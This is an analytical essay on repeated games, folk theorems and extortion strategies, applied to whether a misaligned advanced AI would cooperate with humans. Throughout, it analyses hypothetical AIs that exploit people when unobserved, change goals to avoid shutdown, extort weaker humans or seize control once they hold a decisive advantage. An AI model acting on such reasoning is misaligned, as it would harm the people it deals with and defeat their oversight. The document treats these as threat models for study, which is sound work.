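# Repeated games, reputation and the balance of power as grounds for cooperation between humans and advanced AI

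## The claim that advanced agents would cooperate because it pays

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. One of its best-known findings explains how parties who care only about their own ends can keep cooperating without an authority over them. They expect to deal with each other again, and whoever cheats loses the other's future cooperation.

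Some writers extend this explanation to misaligned AI systems, meaning those whose goals differ from what their makers or users intended. They argue that even a very capable misaligned AI would have to live among humans and other agents, and would find that following cooperative norms served its goals better than breaking them. If they are right, human safety would depend less on giving AI systems the right values, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. But the game-theoretic results hold only under certain conditions, and those conditions might not hold for a powerful enough AI.

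### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeated

The prisoner's dilemma is the usual model of the temptation to cheat. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied such puzzles at the Rand Corporation in 1950. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* retells the story behind the name, in which a prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells and offers each leniency for confessing. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both are worse off if both confess than if both stay silent.

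In the version used here, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The first player's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| First player defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the second player cooperates, the first gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the second player defects, the first gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1, when they could have cooperated and got 3 each. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own.

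The payoffs stand for whatever a player wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that agents who rationally pursue any goals, including unselfish ones, can face a prisoner's dilemma. The two players' payoffs do not need a common scale, because the dilemma depends only on how each player ranks the outcomes. This generality makes the model attractive for thinking about an AI whose goals nobody knows.

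In a repeated game, the same players play a single game, called the stage game, again and again. Later payoffs usually count for less than present ones, by a discount factor δ between 0 and 1 for each round of delay. This factor combines a player's patience with the chance that there will be a next round. If a player values next round's payoff at 96 percent of today's and sees a 94 percent chance that the next round happens, δ is about 0.9. A payoff of x in every round is worth x + δx + δ²x + … = x/(1 − δ).

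Suppose two players with a discount factor of δ = 0.9 each cooperate until the other defects, and defect from then on. Unbroken cooperation is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30 to each. A player who defects at once gets 5, then 1 in every later round, for a discounted total of 5 + 9 = 14, so cooperating is much better. With δ = 0.2, cooperation is worth 3.75 and defection 5.25, so defecting is better. The influence of later rounds on present conduct is called the "shadow of the future", and in the second case it is too weak to sustain cooperation.

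### Intelligence and final goals

The cooperative argument is a reply to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), called the orthogonality thesis. The thesis holds that an agent's intelligence places almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goals could be. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, so a system could plan superbly and want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay. He allows some exceptions, such as a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis concerns which minds are possible, not which ones engineers will build.

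Some critics reject the thesis outright. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that perception, learning and reasoning evolved together with an organism's needs, so evolved intelligence is value-laden from the start. This is a fair objection to picturing a mind as a neutral engine to which someone adds a goal. But evolved values concern what the organism itself needs to survive and flourish, and an AI with values of that sort could still have no use for people.

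People who expect advanced agents to cooperate can fully accept the orthogonality thesis. They argue that goals matter less than they seem to, because intelligent agents with almost any goals will see that cooperating helps achieve them.

### The argument and the conditions it needs

Set out in steps, the reply runs as follows.

1. Advanced AI systems will act in ways that serve their final goals well, whatever those goals are.
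2. They will deal with humans repeatedly, and over time they will gain more from mutual cooperation than from mutual hostility.
3. If an AI breaches a cooperative norm, humans will respond in a way that costs it more than the breach gained.
4. A sufficiently intelligent system will recognise that 2 and 3 are true.
5. Advanced AI systems will therefore behave cooperatively towards humans, whatever their final goals.

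Premises 2 and 3 draw on the folk theorems, which show that patient players can sustain a wide range of outcomes, including cooperation, as equilibria of a repeated game. *Four levers of reciprocity across human societies* lists the requirements: the players care enough about the future (measured by the discount factor), they know enough about each other's past actions to hold one another to account, and they do not know when the interaction will end. Besides sufficient patience, the argument for human–AI cooperation needs no known last round, observable conduct, credible retaliation and rough parity of power.

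Cooperation unravels if both players know which round will be the last. Suppose they know that they will meet exactly ten times. In the tenth round both defect, because no later round remains in which to punish them. Since both will defect in the tenth round whatever happens in the ninth, they have no reason to cooperate in the ninth either, and the same reasoning carries back to the first.

Observable conduct matters because players can't punish a breach they don't notice. An AI that could secretly exploit a trusting partner would receive a payoff of 5 in every round. At a discount factor of δ = 0.9, those payoffs have a present value of 50, compared with 30 for honest cooperation.

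Retaliation has to be credible as well as possible, meaning that the threatener would have an interest in carrying it out after a breach. If a country ran its hospitals and power grid on an AI system, shutting the system down might hurt the country more than the breach did, and the threat would be less likely to deter a system that could foresee this.

The usual lists omit rough parity because the standard models assume it. In those models, the injured player is still there for the next round after every breach, with the same moves available. Between humans and a much stronger AI, this assumption could fail by degrees. Suppose the AI grew strong enough for open hostility to yield it 4 in each round instead of 1. It would then prefer hostility to the 3 it gets from cooperation, so premise 2 would be false and the game would no longer be a prisoner's dilemma. In the extreme case, the AI would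 have a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to take control of the world against all opposition. It would then compare the 30 from continued cooperation with the value of winning outright, which the payoff table does not limit.

Writers who favour the cooperative view sometimes concede the point about parity. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) uses game theory to argue for mutually beneficial equilibria between humans and AI, but grants that humans can no longer enforce an equilibrium once AI surpasses human capabilities. It adds that AI systems' goals are opaque even to their developers, which makes it hard for humans to know what game they are in.

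Premise 4 also has a weakness, because repeated games usually have many equilibria, including permanent mutual defection. An agent that cooperates with a partner who always defects gets 0 instead of the 1 it would get by defecting. It may therefore know that mutual cooperation has a higher payoff and still be unable to bring it about alone. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) makes a broader version of this point against the expectation that more capable systems will become cooperative as a matter of course. In its thought experiment, restaurant-booking systems learn to make phantom reservations for their users, and restaurant systems respond by overbooking. Fully booked restaurants end up with empty tables, although every system did its own job flawlessly. The paper describes cooperation as the process by which a society settles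 on good equilibria and avoids bad ones, and argues that skill at solving tasks does not supply it. The logical point does not depend on the restaurant example.

### Bees, jellyfish and plankton

Kiel Brennan-Marquez's *What would power-seeking, misaligned AGI actually do?* is much more hopeful. The essay was an entry in a contest that the funder Open Philanthropy opened in March 2023 with Schukraft and Favaloro's *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*. It grants that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broadly human-level or greater abilities, may be misaligned and may seek power, but argues that such a system would probably cooperate with humans, avoid them or ignore them.

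The evidence for this claim comes mostly from how humans treat other species. Humans could wipe out bees but have good reason not to, because bees pollinate crops. Humans and jellyfish endanger each other, but a swimmer finds it easier to move down the beach than to fight the jellyfish. Humans ignore plankton. Brennan-Marquez argues that greater capability does not by itself make disaster more likely, since a more capable agent can avoid or cooperate with others more easily, as well as destroy them more easily. The outcome depends on which option has fewer disadvantages for the agent.

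A draft of the essay roughly estimates that AGI's goals would converge with humanity's in 5 percent of cases, conflict with them in 25 percent and be independent of them in 70 percent. It puts the chance of catastrophe at almost zero if the goals converge, 25 percent if they conflict and 2 to 3 percent if they are independent. Those figures give a total of about 8 percent. The draft instead uses 50 percent for conflict in its sum, which would give nearly 15 percent, but it reports about 9. On any of these totals, the chance of catastrophe is far from negligible.

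The comparisons also lend less support to the repeated-game argument than they seem to. Humans spare bees because pollination is hard to replace, and the bees' ability to sting back has little to do with it. Plankton are not playing any game with humans. The case closest to a repeated game is in Ethiopia, where gelada monkeys let wolves roam near their young and the wolves leave the young alone. The leading hypothesis is that the wolves keep other predators away while the monkeys help them find rodents. A wolf that broke the arrangement would presumably be worse off. But according to the essay, the difference in power between these two species is relatively small, so they are much closer to parity than the species in the other comparisons.

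The comparison with other species also depends on which ones are counted. Most species escape human attention because they live in the deep ocean or in extreme climates. According to the draft, conflict arises mainly between species that compete for resources in the same environment. An AI that began in human data centres and drew on human power grids would start out in the same environment as people, so the closer comparison may be rainforest species, which the essay mentions as victims of human indifference.

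### Behaving cooperatively and valuing cooperation

Bostrom distinguishes more sharply between evolved and artificial minds. An intelligent alien from a social species might well feel loyalty to its group, resent free-riders and have "perhaps even a concern with reputation and appearance". An artificial mind need not care intrinsically about any of these, though it could still guard its reputation closely for as long as a good reputation helped it achieve some other goal, such as counting grains of sand.

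Discussions of this subject often conflate the conclusion that advanced AI systems would behave cooperatively with the conclusion that they would come to value cooperation, or the people they cooperate with, for their own sake. Repeated-game theory takes each player's payoffs as given and derives the player's behavior from them, so it bears only on the first conclusion. Even if it fully established that conclusion, it would not refute the orthogonality thesis.

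*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2025) gives an example of cooperation without concern for the other party. A superintelligent AI wants to make paperclips, needs zinc that humans own, and gives human welfare zero weight. It would gain most from unpunished theft, less from trade, and least from punished theft. When humans can credibly punish theft, the AI trades, but it still gives their welfare no weight.

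Repeated dealings eventually led humans to value keeping their word, which makes it tempting to expect the same of AI. The standard explanation for the human case appears in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, a page in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superintelligent AI would be fatal to humanity. A reputation for honesty benefits people who deal with each other repeatedly, but the benefit lies far in the future, and natural selection could more easily produce a general distaste for cheating than a talent for working out when cheating is safe. The page argues that gradient descent, the step-by-step numerical adjustment that trains neural networks, probably would not find the same shortcut. It allows that weaker systems may keep deals if their training teaches them to talk like honourable people, but predicts, from argument rather than experiment,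 that this disposition will fail in a superintelligence.

Strategic considerations could also give an AI reason to change its own values. Bostrom notes that an agent might miss good deals if potential partners could not trust it, and might therefore adopt promise-keeping as a final goal and let others verify the change. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) develops this idea, opening with a story about a paperclip-maximising AI that fears its programmers will switch it off. The AI rewrites its goals to give the programmers' wishes equal weight, calculating that this will lead to more paperclips than a mere promise would. This makes sense only if the AI cares how others will treat it and they can at least partly observe its goals. Miller and colleagues argue that such cases refute a strong orthogonality thesis, which holds that any goal can be combined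 with any level of intelligence in every environment. The cases do not refute a weaker thesis, which holds that each combination is possible in at least one environment. They also say that an AI far more powerful than everything around it would have no such reason to change its goals, because it would not have to worry about how others treated it.

An AI that has not changed its goals in this way will behave well only as long as it has incentives to. Bostrom imagines a superintelligence whose only aim is to calculate the decimals of pi. It would promote human welfare if people arranged matters so that doing so yielded the most decimals. If it later found itself in a situation where destroying humanity would yield more, "its behavior would instantly take a sinister turn".

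## What the folk theorems prove

A short calculation shows exactly how patient the players must be to sustain cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The folk theorems extend this result to nearly every repeated game and to a wide range of outcomes, many of them much worse for one side than mutual cooperation.

### The grim trigger calculation

Game theorists write T (temptation) for the payoff from defecting against a cooperator, R (reward) for mutual cooperation, P (punishment) for mutual defection and S (sucker's payoff) for cooperating with a defector. In the table used here, T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. A player using a trigger strategy cooperates until the other side defects, then punishes it. Under the harshest such strategy, the grim trigger, the player punishes forever.

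Suppose the second player follows a grim trigger. If the first player always cooperates, the payoff is R in every round, worth R/(1 − δ). If the first player defects now, the payoff is T once. From then on the second player defects, and the first can do no better than to defect too and collect P. Cooperating is at least as good when

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP. Rearranged, this is δ(T − P) ≥ T − R, so the condition is

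δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 1/2. Waiting a few rounds before defecting doesn't change the threshold, because after any run of cooperation the rest of the game is the same as it was at the start.

Each player has to pass this test separately. Suppose one player's temptation is 10 instead of 5. That player's threshold is 7/9, about 0.78, so cooperation fails if both players have a discount factor of 0.7. Now suppose the two also play a second such game with the roles reversed, and a breach in either game ends cooperation in both. Each player then weighs a combined temptation of 15 against a combined reward of 6 and punishment of 2. The threshold falls to 9/13, about 0.69, and cooperation holds. If the same player has the larger temptation in both games, the threshold stays at 7/9. Conitzer, in *AI Agents May Cooperate Better If They Don’t Resemble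 Us*, describes this effect with two committees, where cooperation is possible only if each player chairs one of them. An AI with the upper hand in all its dealings with humans would be like a player who chairs both committees.

### Known and unknown endings

Grim trigger deters defection by threatening to end future cooperation. If both players know which round is last, there is no future cooperation to lose in that round, so both defect. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier round, whether the game has ten rounds or a thousand. Rasmusen (2005), in *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information*, points out that even threats that a player would not carry out cannot sustain cooperation here, because constant defection is the only Nash equilibrium outcome.

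Cooperation can be sustained when the players don't know which round will be the last. Suppose they are perfectly patient, but each round has a 60 percent chance of leading to another. Then δ = 0.6, which is above the threshold, even though the game lasts only two and a half rounds on average. In every round they reach, the players can expect as many more rounds as they could in the first.

However, the chance of the game ending must not rise to certainty. Rasmusen contrasts a game with a constant chance of ending with one that will end at an unknown time before a fixed date. In the second, the time remaining shrinks to nothing, so the game behaves like one with a known last round. An AI system that is certain to be replaced within two years, on a day it cannot predict, has this kind of deadline.

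There are two well-known ways round the unravelling. If the stage game has several equilibria, players can agree to play a good one in the last round if everyone has cooperated and a bad one otherwise, as lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare explain. This doesn't work in the prisoner's dilemma, which has only one equilibrium. The other way relies on doubt about the opponent. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, suppose that each player has a small chance of being "crazy", meaning committed to cooperating until someone defects. In a long enough game, a sane player will then cooperate until near the end, because defecting early would lose the chance of many cooperative rounds with a crazy partner.

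### The payoffs that players can sustain

To compare repeated games with single ones, theorists multiply a player's discounted total by 1 − δ, which turns it into an average per round. At δ = 0.9, the total of 30 from cooperation becomes an average of 3.

A pair of average payoffs is feasible if the players can produce it by mixing the stage game's outcomes. If they cooperate in half the rounds and the first player exploits the second in the other half, the averages are about 4 and 1.5. On a graph with one player's payoff on each axis, the feasible payoffs fill the four-sided figure whose corners are the table's four payoff pairs, (3, 3), (0, 5), (5, 0) and (1, 1).

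A player's minmax payoff is the lowest payoff the others can force on that player when the player responds as well as possible. In the prisoner's dilemma, the worst the other side can do is defect, and the best response is to defect as well, so the minmax payoff is 1. A set of payoffs is individually rational if every player gets more than their minmax payoff. No equilibrium can give a player less than the minmax payoff, because the player could do better by choosing the best response to the others in every round.

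The feasible payoffs that give both players more than 1 form a kite. Its bottom corner is mutual defection at (1, 1) and its top corner is mutual cooperation at (3, 3). The side corners are at about (4.3, 1) and (1, 4.3), where one player takes nearly all the gains and the other does no better than under permanent mutual defection. According to the folk theorems, sufficiently patient players can sustain any point inside this kite.

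### Making the punishments credible

The oldest version concerns Nash equilibria. It is called a "folk theorem" because game theorists knew it in the 1950s but nobody had published it. The players follow an agreed plan, and if one departs from it, the others hold that player to the minmax payoff forever. A patient enough player loses more from this punishment than they can gain from a single breach.

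A Nash equilibrium may rest on a threat that the punisher would refuse to carry out. It requires only that no player gains by changing strategy while the others keep theirs, and if the threat works, nobody ever has to carry it out. Reinhard Selten's subgame-perfect equilibrium formalizes the idea of a credible threat. It excludes empty threats by requiring the players' strategies to be in equilibrium from every point of the game onward, including points after a breach.

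Aumann's Nobel lecture, *War and Peace* (2005), illustrates the difference with two players, Rowena and Colin. Rowena divides a sum either evenly, so that each gets 10, or greedily, so that she gets 100 and Colin gets 1. At the same time, Colin either acquiesces or punishes, and if he punishes, both get nothing. When they play once, Rowena is greedy and Colin acquiesces. When they play repeatedly, Colin can threaten to punish forever after the first greedy division. Rowena would gain 90 at once and lose 10 in every later round, so the threat deters her if δ is at least 0.9. But if she were greedy anyway, Colin would do better to acquiesce, because by punishing forever he would lose 1 in every round and gain nothing in return.

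Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, avoided the problem by using a milder punishment. After a breach, the players switch permanently to a Nash equilibrium of the stage game. This is credible because no player can gain by departing alone from an equilibrium. The method sustains only outcomes that every player prefers to the stage-game equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, this restriction does not exclude any outcomes, because mutual defection is both the equilibrium and the minmax point, and grim trigger is already subgame perfect. But in Rowena and Colin's game, the only equilibrium gives Rowena 100, so reverting to it would reward her.

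In 1976 Aumann and Lloyd Shapley, and independently Ariel Rubinstein, proved a version of the folk theorem in which punishments are credible and every individually rational payoff can be reached. It holds only for players who do not discount the future. In their proof, punishment lasts just long enough to make a breach unprofitable, and anyone who fails to punish is punished in turn. Aumann compares this to a driver who does not offer a policeman a bribe and a policeman who refuses bribes, both for fear of being reported.

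Discounting can break this chain when punishing hurts the punisher more than the culprit, as Fudenberg and Maskin show. Each punishment must then be heavier than the one it enforces. Without discounting, the players can always achieve this by making the punishment longer, but with discounting, the distant part of a long punishment hardly counts.

For two players, Fudenberg and Maskin solved this by having both sides punish each other simultaneously for a fixed number of rounds and then return to the agreed plan. Any departure during the punishment restarts it. The method works for Rowena and Colin at δ = 0.95. After a breach, Rowena divides greedily and Colin punishes for thirteen rounds, during which both get nothing. Then they go back to dividing evenly.

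- Rowena's even divisions are worth 200 in all. One greedy division followed by the punishment is worth about 197.5, so she does not breach.
- Colin, at the start of the punishment, can expect about 102.7 if he goes through with it. If he gives in for one round he collects 1, but he restarts the clock and his total falls to about 98.5.

Colin's threat is now credible because punishing is the quickest way back to the good outcome.

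With three or more players, mutual punishment may be impossible, and the theorem can fail. In Fudenberg and Maskin's counterexample, three players each pick one of two options, and each gets 1 if all three choices match and 0 otherwise. Any two can hold the third to 0 by choosing differently from each other, but then they get 0 themselves. If all three tossed coins, they would average 1/4. No subgame-perfect equilibrium gives them less than that, however patient they are, because the punishments needed to support lower payoffs are not credible.

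The theorem holds again under full dimensionality, which requires the set of feasible, individually rational payoffs to have as many dimensions as there are players, so that one player's payoff can change while the others' stay fixed. The players can then minmax a culprit for a while and afterwards give everyone who took part in the punishment a small permanent bonus. If the players are patient enough, the bonus outweighs what they lost by punishing. Sugaya (2015), in *Characterizing the limit set of perfect and public equilibrium payoffs*, gives the intuition that if a punisher has the same preferences as the culprit, rewarding the punisher also rewards the culprit. The same difficulty would arise if people relied on some copies of an AI to help punish another copy with identical goals.

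### Too many equilibria

The folk theorems show that cooperation can be an equilibrium, but they give no reason to expect it over the alternatives. Permanent cooperation is a subgame-perfect outcome of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and, as Rasmusen remarks, "so is practically anything else", including permanent defection.

Exploitation can be as stable as fair cooperation. Suppose the first player defects in every odd round and cooperates in every even one, while the second always cooperates. If either departs from this pattern, both defect permanently. At δ = 0.9, a second player who is about to be exploited can expect about 14.2 by submitting and 10 by refusing. In the even rounds, cooperating is worth about 15.8 and defecting 14. The second player therefore does better by continuing to cooperate, even though it gets only about half of the 30 that fair cooperation would bring and the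 first player gets about 40. The same mathematics can support a fair arrangement between humans and an AI or an exploitative one, with either side as the exploiter.

*Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems* (jessicata, 2023) takes this point to an extreme. A hundred people share a room, and in each round everyone names a number between 30 and 100. The average becomes the temperature in degrees Celsius, and everyone would like it cooler. The plan is for everyone to name 99. If anyone departs from the plan, they all name 100 in the next round, and they go back to 99 once everyone has complied. One person who names 30 lowers the temperature to 98.3 for one round, but the next round is at 100 instead of 99. With a discount factor above 0.7, the later loss outweighs the gain, so no one departs from the plan and the room stays at 99.

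Some readers found this absurd. One commenter objected that nobody has any reason to punish someone for turning the heat down, especially if the people in the room can talk to each other. *Milder temperature makes a hell stable* also rejects the example as stated, arguing that the equilibrium is not robust.

A 1959 result of Aumann's, which he recalls in his lecture, is a formal counterpart to the point about talking. It concerns equilibria from which no group of players can gain by deviating together. The hot room fails this stricter test, since all hundred people could agree to name 30. Permanent defection in the prisoner's dilemma also fails it. But the exploitative arrangement passes, because it lies on the outer edge of the kite, where the exploited player can gain only at the exploiter's expense. Good communication could therefore help humans and an AI escape mutual hostility but still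 leave the terms unfair.

The theorems also leave open how much patience is enough. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2019), in *Repeated Games Without Public Randomization*, observe that the case for cooperation through repetition is much more plausible if the required discount factor is 0.7 than if it is 0.9999. They give a way to calculate a sufficient discount factor for a given outcome when the players are equally patient. The calculation requires knowing the payoffs, and humans would have to guess at the payoffs of an AI whose goals are opaque.

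### Unequal patience

The versions above assume that every player has the same discount factor. An AI that could run indefinitely might care about the distant future far more than people do. In the grim trigger calculation, the less patient side is then more likely to cheat. Someone who values next year's payoffs at 95 percent of this year's is easily patient enough to cooperate if each round lasts a year. If a round lasts thirty years, the same person's discount factor per round is 0.95³⁰, about 0.21, and defecting is better. A patient AI that foresaw this would have no reason to cooperate either.

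Lehrer and Pauzner (1999), in *Repeated Games with Differential Time Preferences*, showed that two players who differ in patience can also both gain by trading payoffs over time, with the impatient one taking the better payoffs early and the patient one taking them later. Their average payoffs can then lie outside the set feasible for equally patient players.

People find such trades without much trouble. In *Coordination with Differential Time Preferences*, Agranov, Kim and Yariv (2023) had 204 participants play repeated games in pairs. In each round, the pair could coordinate on which player got 6 and which got 1, and both got nothing if they failed to coordinate. The experimenters gave the players different chances of continuing, to create different discount factors, and let each pair chat before the game. When the chances of continuing were 90 and 30 percent, the impatient player nearly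 always got the 6 for the first two or three rounds, and the patient player got it from then on. With a switch after two rounds, the discounted average payoffs are about 5.1 for the patient player and 5.6 for the impatient one, although the two payoffs in any round never add up to more than 7. Even a small difference, 40 percent against 30, made failures to coordinate less common than when both had 30 percent. The difference made it obvious who should get the 6 first, and the folk theorems don't provide this kind of help in choosing an equilibrium.

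These trades were stable because the impatient player still preferred 1 to the 0 that came from refusing, but many other trades are unstable. Suppose humans with a discount factor of 0.5 and an AI with one of 0.99 are in a prisoner's dilemma. They agree that the humans will exploit the AI for ten rounds and that the AI will exploit the humans forever after. At the outset, both sides prefer this to steady cooperation. The humans value the agreement at about 10, compared with 6 for cooperation, and the AI values it at about 452, compared with 300. But from the eleventh round on, the humans would get 0 in every round by keeping the agreement and 1 by defecting, so they would break it. The AI would foresee this and never accept the agreement. Lehrer and Pauzner proved that many such plans remain unsustainable however patient the players become. Sugaya states the requirement that each player's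 payoffs from every later round onward must average at least the minmax.

A long-lived AI might therefore offer humans generous terms now in exchange for most of what comes later, and the humans might sensibly accept. Most of the people living under the later terms would not have enjoyed the early gains. The equilibrium would guarantee them only their minmax payoff at that time, which could have fallen if the AI had grown stronger.

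However, an AI that could exist for a long time may still be impatient. A system that expects its developers to retrain it next month, or whose goals concern only its current task, could have a lower discount factor than the people it deals with. The prospect of future rewards and punishments would then do little to restrain it.

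## How much cooperation guarantees the weaker side

The folk theorems describe outcomes that patient players could sustain, but they don't guarantee cooperation. Every equilibrium gives a player at least the minmax payoff, and nothing more is assured. For humans dealing with an AI, that minimum is whatever the AI could not take away if it tried, and it would probably fall as the AI became more capable.

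### The Work/Trade game

In the prisoner's dilemma, both sides have the same moves and the same incentive to defect. A game with separate roles more closely matches the position of people whose labour an AI wants. In each round, the humans either work for the AI or withhold their work, and the AI either trades, paying for what it gets, or takes without paying. The human payoff is listed first.

| | AI trades | AI takes |
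|---|---|---|
| Humans work | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Humans withhold | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

Humans who withhold live on what they make for themselves, which is worth 1. If the game is played once, the AI does better by taking no matter what the humans do, so the humans withhold and both sides get 1. In the repeated game, only the AI has a reason to break an agreement to work and trade, because the agreement already gives humans their best payoff. Equal trade therefore needs the AI's discount factor to be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2.

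Both minmax payoffs are 1. The AI can hurt the humans most by taking, and the humans can hurt the AI most by withholding. These actions are also best responses to each other, so neither side can be held below 1. As in the prisoner's dilemma, patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs above these floors. The humans' average could therefore be anything from just over 1 up to 3, and the AI's anything from just over 1 to nearly 4.33. The AI would approach 4.33 by trading in slightly more than a third of the rounds and taking in the rest. These ranges already favour the AI, even though the two floors are equal.

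### Human vulnerability

Now suppose the AI becomes able to seize what humans have even when they withhold it. Their payoff from withholding while the AI takes falls from 1 to 0, and so does their floor. Equal trade is still an equilibrium at the same discount factor of 1/2, but arrangements much worse for humans become equilibria too. The AI could take in nine rounds out of ten and trade in the tenth, which would give humans an average of about 0.3. Humans with a floor of 1 would refuse and live on their own produce, but with a floor of 0 they do better to accept.

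*Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski, 2016) studies a game in which one player can replace partners, who then earn nothing for a while. In theory, the game still has fair equilibria, but it also has equilibria in which the powerful player keeps almost all the wealth.

If the AI could kill people whatever they did, the floor would be the value they put on being dead, which could be far below 0 on this scale. Even a narrower power, to hurt people more for withholding work than for working, would make withholding worse for humans than submitting. They would then be in the position of Colin in Aumann's example, who can punish Rowena only by hurting himself.

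An AI could also lower the floor without new weapons, by acting unpredictably or by predicting what people will do. Suppose people can hide a reserve worth 1 in either of two places, and the AI can search only one. If they know where it will search, they always keep the reserve. If it chooses by tossing a coin, they keep the reserve half the time, and the floor is 1/2. Fudenberg and Maskin allow for such random punishments when they calculate minmax payoffs. But if the AI could predict where people would hide the reserve, they would never keep it. The usual definition of the minmax payoff assumes that neither side can predict the outcome of the other's random choices, and an AI that was much better at prediction might violate that assumption.

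### AI independence

A different change happens when the AI learns to manage without human work, for example by building robots that do the same jobs. Its payoff when humans withhold then rises from 1 to some larger number x. This is its outside option, meaning what it gets if the other side stops contributing. If it breaches, it gets 5 once and x in every later round, so equal trade requires

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δx/(1 − δ), which gives δ ≥ 2/(5 − x).

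The table shows how the threshold rises with x. The last column gives the limit on what humans can average in any equilibrium, if their floor is 0 and both sides are equally patient.

| AI's outside option (x) | Discount factor needed for equal trade | Limit on the human average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 3 |
| 2.5 | 0.8 | 3 |
| 3 | none suffices | below 3 |
| 4 | none suffices | below 1.5 |
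| 4.5 | none suffices | below 0.75 |

Once x reaches 3, the AI gets as much without humans as it does from trading equally with them, so it has nothing to lose by a breach. Some trade can survive beyond this point, on terms worse for humans. At x = 4, human work adds at most 1 to the AI's payoff per round, while trading instead of taking lowers that payoff by 2, so the AI will trade in fewer than half the rounds. Humans get 3 when it trades and 0 when it takes, so they average less than 1.5 per round. With one trade every three rounds, they would average about 1, and an AI with a discount factor above about 0.81 would keep to this arrangement.

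Human vulnerability and AI independence both destroy parity. Vulnerability lowers the worst outcome humans might have to accept, while independence lowers the best they can hope for. An AI that controlled every weapon but relied on human technicians for its electricity could treat them very badly and would still need them. An AI that had its own power plants and factories but could not reach human farms would leave people with their floor of 1 and little prospect of more. Thompson models a dominant AI that limits itself to taxing humans because it gains from their future output. This restraint also weakens as the AI needs that output less.

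### Extortion

The folk theorems leave open how the two sides divide the gains above their guaranteed minimums. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that one player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can use a strategy they call extortion. In the long run, the extortioner's gain over the mutual-defection payoff of 1 is a fixed multiple, greater than 1, of the other player's gain, whatever the other player does. The extortioner remembers only the last round and cooperates with a set probability after each of its four possible results.

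Here is their example with a multiple of 3, using the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

| Last round | Extortioner's gain over 1, minus three times the other's | Chance that the extortioner cooperates next |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 − 6 = −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | −1 − 12 = −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
| Only the other player cooperated | 4 + 3 = 7 | 0 + 7/26 = 7/26 |
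| Both defected | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |

Each number in the last column is the middle column's number divided by 26, plus 1 if the extortioner has just cooperated or 0 if it has just defected. (Any divisor of 13 or more would keep the numbers between 0 and 1.) Over a long game, the extortioner must switch from cooperation to defection about as often as it switches back, so the average change in its chance of cooperating is zero. That change is always 1/26 of the middle column, so the middle column must average zero too, which makes the extortioner's average gain three times the other player's. Press and Dyson proved the general result by setting a determinant to zero, so theorists call these "zero-determinant" strategies.

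If the other player always defects, both get 1. If the other player tosses a coin in each round, the extortioner averages about 2.56 and the other 1.52. If the other player always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates in only seven rounds out of eleven, and the averages are about 3.73 and 1.91. The other player can choose how much both sides gain but can't change the ratio between their gains, even with a longer memory.

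As the extortioner demands a larger multiple, its best score approaches 4.33, while the victim's falls towards 1 and the victim's reason to cooperate disappears. *Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief* (2013) contrasts extortion with the all-or-nothing threats behind the folk theorems. A trigger strategy punishes any departure from the plan, whereas an extortioner rewards each bit of extra cooperation and keeps most of the benefit.

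In the Work/Trade game, only the AI can raise its average above what equal trade gives, and it can do so without choosing its probabilities precisely. Suppose it trades at random in a fraction q of the rounds. Humans average 3q by working and 1 by withholding, so they do better by working when q is above 1/3. At q = 1/2, they average 1.5 by working and the AI averages 4. If their guaranteed minimum has fallen to 0, they average only q by withholding, so they do better by working however rarely the AI trades.

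*Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021) analyses a game with the same structure and finds that such an arrangement is stable only if the weaker side can see how often the stronger one cooperates. If humans judged the AI by the last round alone, they would have to keep working after it took, and it would then take every time. If they can see its whole record, they can insist that it trade in half the rounds, and can stop working if it trades less. Good records would protect humans from total exploitation but would also make moderate exploitation easier to sustain.

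### Yielding and refusing

Press and Dyson distinguish between a player who adapts and one who has a "theory of mind" about the opponent. The adapting player makes small changes to its own strategy and keeps those that raise its score. Against a fixed extortioner, these changes lead it towards full cooperation. Press and Dyson simulated ten adapting players facing an extortioner with a multiple of 5, and all ten ended up cooperating fully. The extortioner's score averaged about 3.94 and the adapting players' about 1.59. They did not prove that this always happens. A government would be an adapting player if it reviewed its dealings with an AI each year and kept every change that had improved its own results.

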